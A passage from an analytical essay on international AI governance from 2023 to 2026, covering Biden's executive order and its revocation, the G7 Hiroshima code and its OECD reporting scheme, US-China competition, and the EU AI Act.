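Thierer and Smuha disagree about how early regulation affects a country's own companies. In Smuha's example, it gives them a head start, but only if other countries later adopt similar rules. Otherwise, the companies that complied first have spent money without gaining an advantage, which is roughly what Thierer fears. The order was a poor test of either view because it mainly required companies to report on their work, and reporting probably cost little compared with training a model above the threshold.

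### The contest with China

In a South China Morning Post commentary, *Emerging US-China AI arms race undermines their leadership in global standards*, Jamy presented the order as part of an American attempt to shape global AI standards. Jamy argued that the United States and China both wanted to lead the debate but were unwilling to engage directly with each other, so someone else might have to bring countries together. Jamy also doubted that the order would achieve much at home, given the political influence of American technology companies.

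Some American statements and actions support this reading. The White House note for Harris's speech said that AI must serve the people's interest, not that of tech companies or "authoritarian governments". Harris also announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI, and according to Raul and Mushka, China was not among them. About two weeks before the order, the administration had tightened limits on selling advanced chips to China.

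China had proposed its own global AI principles 12 days before the G7 code appeared. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In a letter dated 23 October, China's UN ambassador sent the Secretary-General the text (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

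Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) would fit in the G7 code. In it, the Chinese government called for risk-based testing, human control of AI, protection of personal data and work on climate change. The larger differences are about who should decide. China wanted a stronger voice for developing countries and supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development.

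The initiative's complaint about "exclusive groups" seems to be aimed more at American chip controls than at the G7 code. Its next sentence condemns "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which describes the chip controls but not the code. The phrase could refer to the G7, whose members are all wealthy democracies, but the G7 code did nothing to stop other countries from developing AI.

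Two facts fit badly with the idea of a Western race against China. Japan, which is in the G7 but not usually counted as Western, led the work on the code. China was also already ahead on binding rules, having regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, as the Verfassungsblog post notes. If the aim was to regulate first, the G7 and the United States had already lost. They could still hope that more countries would copy their approach than China's, but that contest for influence could last for decades.

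China's signature at Bletchley is the most awkward of the three. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Raimondo and called for collaboration on the risks of advanced models. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wu also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. Sunak said in 2026 that leaving China out would have been easiest. He had discussed the invitation with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan because he wanted to be "aligned" with Washington.

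Sunak's account also shows how far the cooperation went. Britain invited China to the broad discussions and held separate sessions for "likeminded countries".

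## What became of the code and the order, December 2023 to 2026

If governments were racing in October 2023 to set norms for AI, others should have adopted the winners' norms. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The code survived, and by March 2026 a group of 66 countries and regions supported it, at least in spirit. Whether they have adopted it depends on what they and the companies based there do in practice.

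### The Friends Group

In December 2023 the G7's ministers finished the wider policy framework they had promised. Teramura and Iida list its four parts in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025): an OECD report on generative AI, the 12 principles for all AI actors, the code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation.

Kishida then looked for support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 he launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. The group had 59 members by November 2025, when the list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications included India, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam but not China. It reached 66 in March 2026.

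Joining the group commits a government to very little. Teramura and Iida, who both worked on the process for the Japanese government, wrote that members "are expected to support the spirit" of the principles and the code. Members don't have to pass a law or make their companies follow either text. When the group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 of the 66 members took part, nine of them at ministerial level, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

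The Tokyo meeting produced an action plan, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) described as voluntary. The plan consists mainly of workshops, seminars, training courses and websites. Some entries describe things companies were doing anyway. Anthropic's entry, for example, mentions its existing safety policy and its index of how people use AI, and the entry from the software company Autodesk mentions free software for students. Japan and Singapore's project to compare the code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, is more promising. If the two texts match closely, companies could use the same procedures for both, and the code would have some practical influence in a region where the G7 has no members.

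### How a company reports, and who checks

In March 2024 the G7's ministers asked the OECD for tools to monitor how companies apply the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The OECD opened the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025.

A company can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It fills in a questionnaire with seven sections, which together cover the code's 11 actions. The first version had 39 questions, including some on how the company identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The company must answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again every year. The OECD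 publishes the answers in full under the company's name.

Hardly anyone checks the companies' reports. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff verify that a company is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove a company from its list of participants for giving false information or acting contrary to its report, but the published rules don't assign anyone to look for such cases.

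By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from more than 40 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google probably did too. Other participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, are far from the frontier of AI development.

Meta and xAI have not reported. The French developer Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to do so by May 2026, according to the OECD (2026), but it had not reported by the end of November. Amazon reported in 2025 and pledged to report again, but had not yet done so either. Fewer than half of the organisations that made the pledge had filed a new report. The rest still have time, because the OECD will include any report it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. No Chinese developer has reported, and probably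 none based in China could, since China does not appear to meet any of the eligibility conditions.

The participants' nationalities suggest that governments recruited many of them. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, ten of the 35 came from France. If companies were adopting the norm for their own reasons, participation would probably not follow the G7 calendar so closely.

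Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), studied the first 24 reports. These ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most of the answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the leading model developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues still thought the reporting was useful, partly because filling in the form helped companies find gaps in their own procedures.

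The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler, partly to attract smaller firms, and combines tick-box answers with written ones. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported by September built or used agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. The new format makes it easier to count and compare answers than it was with the 2025 reports. The companies still report on themselves, though, and their tick-box answers are no easier to verify than their written ones.

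### The process disappears from the leaders' texts

The G7's leaders still referred to the process in their statement on AI at the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. They promised to use its results to build trust in AI, and named the Friends Group among the initiatives through which they would work with developing countries. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers welcomed the revised reporting scheme, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*.

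Less than three weeks later, the leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations. None mentioned the process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The leaders did discuss AI at the summit, including supply chains, incident sharing and the protection of children, and they had lunch with the heads of several AI companies.

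*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), written during the summit, suggests why the leaders' attention had moved elsewhere. Kirton, of the G7 Research Group in Toronto, described two recent shocks. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, and a days-old American ban stopped people in other countries, including G7 members, from using the newest US models. A questionnaire about risk management would not have helped much with either. The OECD has continued to collect reports, so the omission does not mean that the G7 has abandoned the code. But the code, which leaders launched in their own names, is now mainly a matter for ministers and officials.

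### The order and its successors

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, so the agencies' work did not all disappear at once.

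The reporting duty did not survive. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. The threshold of 10^26 operations lasted longer because California used it in 2025 to define the models covered by its own frontier AI law, though this was a limited form of adoption, by an American state rather than a foreign government.

Government testing of AI models survived better than reporting. The AI safety institute that Raimondo had announced at Bletchley signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the center in May 2026. So xAI lets the US government test its models before release, although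 it has not reported under the G7 scheme.

Other parts of Biden's programme also continued in a changed form. In April 2025 the White House budget office rewrote the rules for agencies' own use of AI, but agencies kept their chief AI officers. A national security memorandum commissioned under Biden's order remained in force for more than 16 months after the order ended, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026.

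Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It uses different means to address a problem similar to the one behind Biden's reporting duty, which is how the government can learn about a dangerous model in time.

| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation on companies | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Those the government designates in a classified process, based on hacking ability |
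| What the government receives | Information on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release |

The newer order could let officials examine a model themselves, whereas Biden's order entitled them only to the company's account of its own tests. But a company can refuse access, and even if it agrees, the government sees the model only when training is largely over. Tanner and colleagues also noted that the newer order does not mention testing, and that it is unclear how the 30 days of access relate to the center's existing work.

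An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, attributed the cut to a compromise between officials worried about security and those who feared that regulation would slow the industry. They doubted that the order would change much, because most large developers already had testing agreements. Still, it was a notable step for an administration that had cancelled mandatory reporting. After Mythos, one of Trump's economic advisers suggested a licensing system modelled on the approval of new medicines, which would have gone much further than anything Biden ordered.

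### Rules made elsewhere

The EU now has the strongest claim to have set binding rules for the companies that the code and the order addressed. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

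The AI Act and the G7 scheme overlap considerably. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It found that 80% of the scheme's questions concern matters that the EU's rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align at least partly with the EU requirements. A company can therefore reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in its report to the OECD. This may help the G7 scheme grow, though partly because EU law has already made companies do the work.

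The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, open to all 193 member states. A UN scientific panel presented a report there, but its chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

China went further towards a permanent institution. At a conference in Shanghai that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The Friends Group has more than twice as many members, but founding an organisation is a larger step than supporting the spirit of a document, though how much larger will depend on what the new organisation does.

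The United States also continued to compete for influence over AI policy, but it changed what it wanted other countries to copy. In 2023 Harris went to London to promote American safety measures as a model. In June 2026 the United States gathered signatures from 34 other countries for a joint statement that favoured economic growth through AI.

### Why the code outlasted the order

The American leadership Smuha had seen in the order was shallow, because it depended on a president with little more than a year left in office. Trump could not have removed a statute on his first day, though the EU's delays show that a statute would not have been safe either.

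The code had no firmer legal basis than the order. The most likely reason it survived is that it required so little. It placed no duty on Trump's government, and American companies could ignore it, so he had no need to revoke it. The United States was still on the Friends Group's list in November 2025, ten months after he cancelled the order. He had also attended the Kananaskis summit, where the leaders endorsed further use of the process.

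The code's low demands only partly explain why it lasted, since many undemanding declarations are forgotten within a year. Japan's government also kept promoting it, and the OECD had staff to run the reporting scheme. Without their support, the code might have had no more effect after 2023 than the Bletchley Declaration's phrases about transparency.

Some supporters want to make the G7 code stricter. In 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments could consider companies' reports when awarding contracts, and recommended that companies disclose whether outsiders had audited their answers. Such changes would make the reports more useful but could also drive companies away. Participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports.
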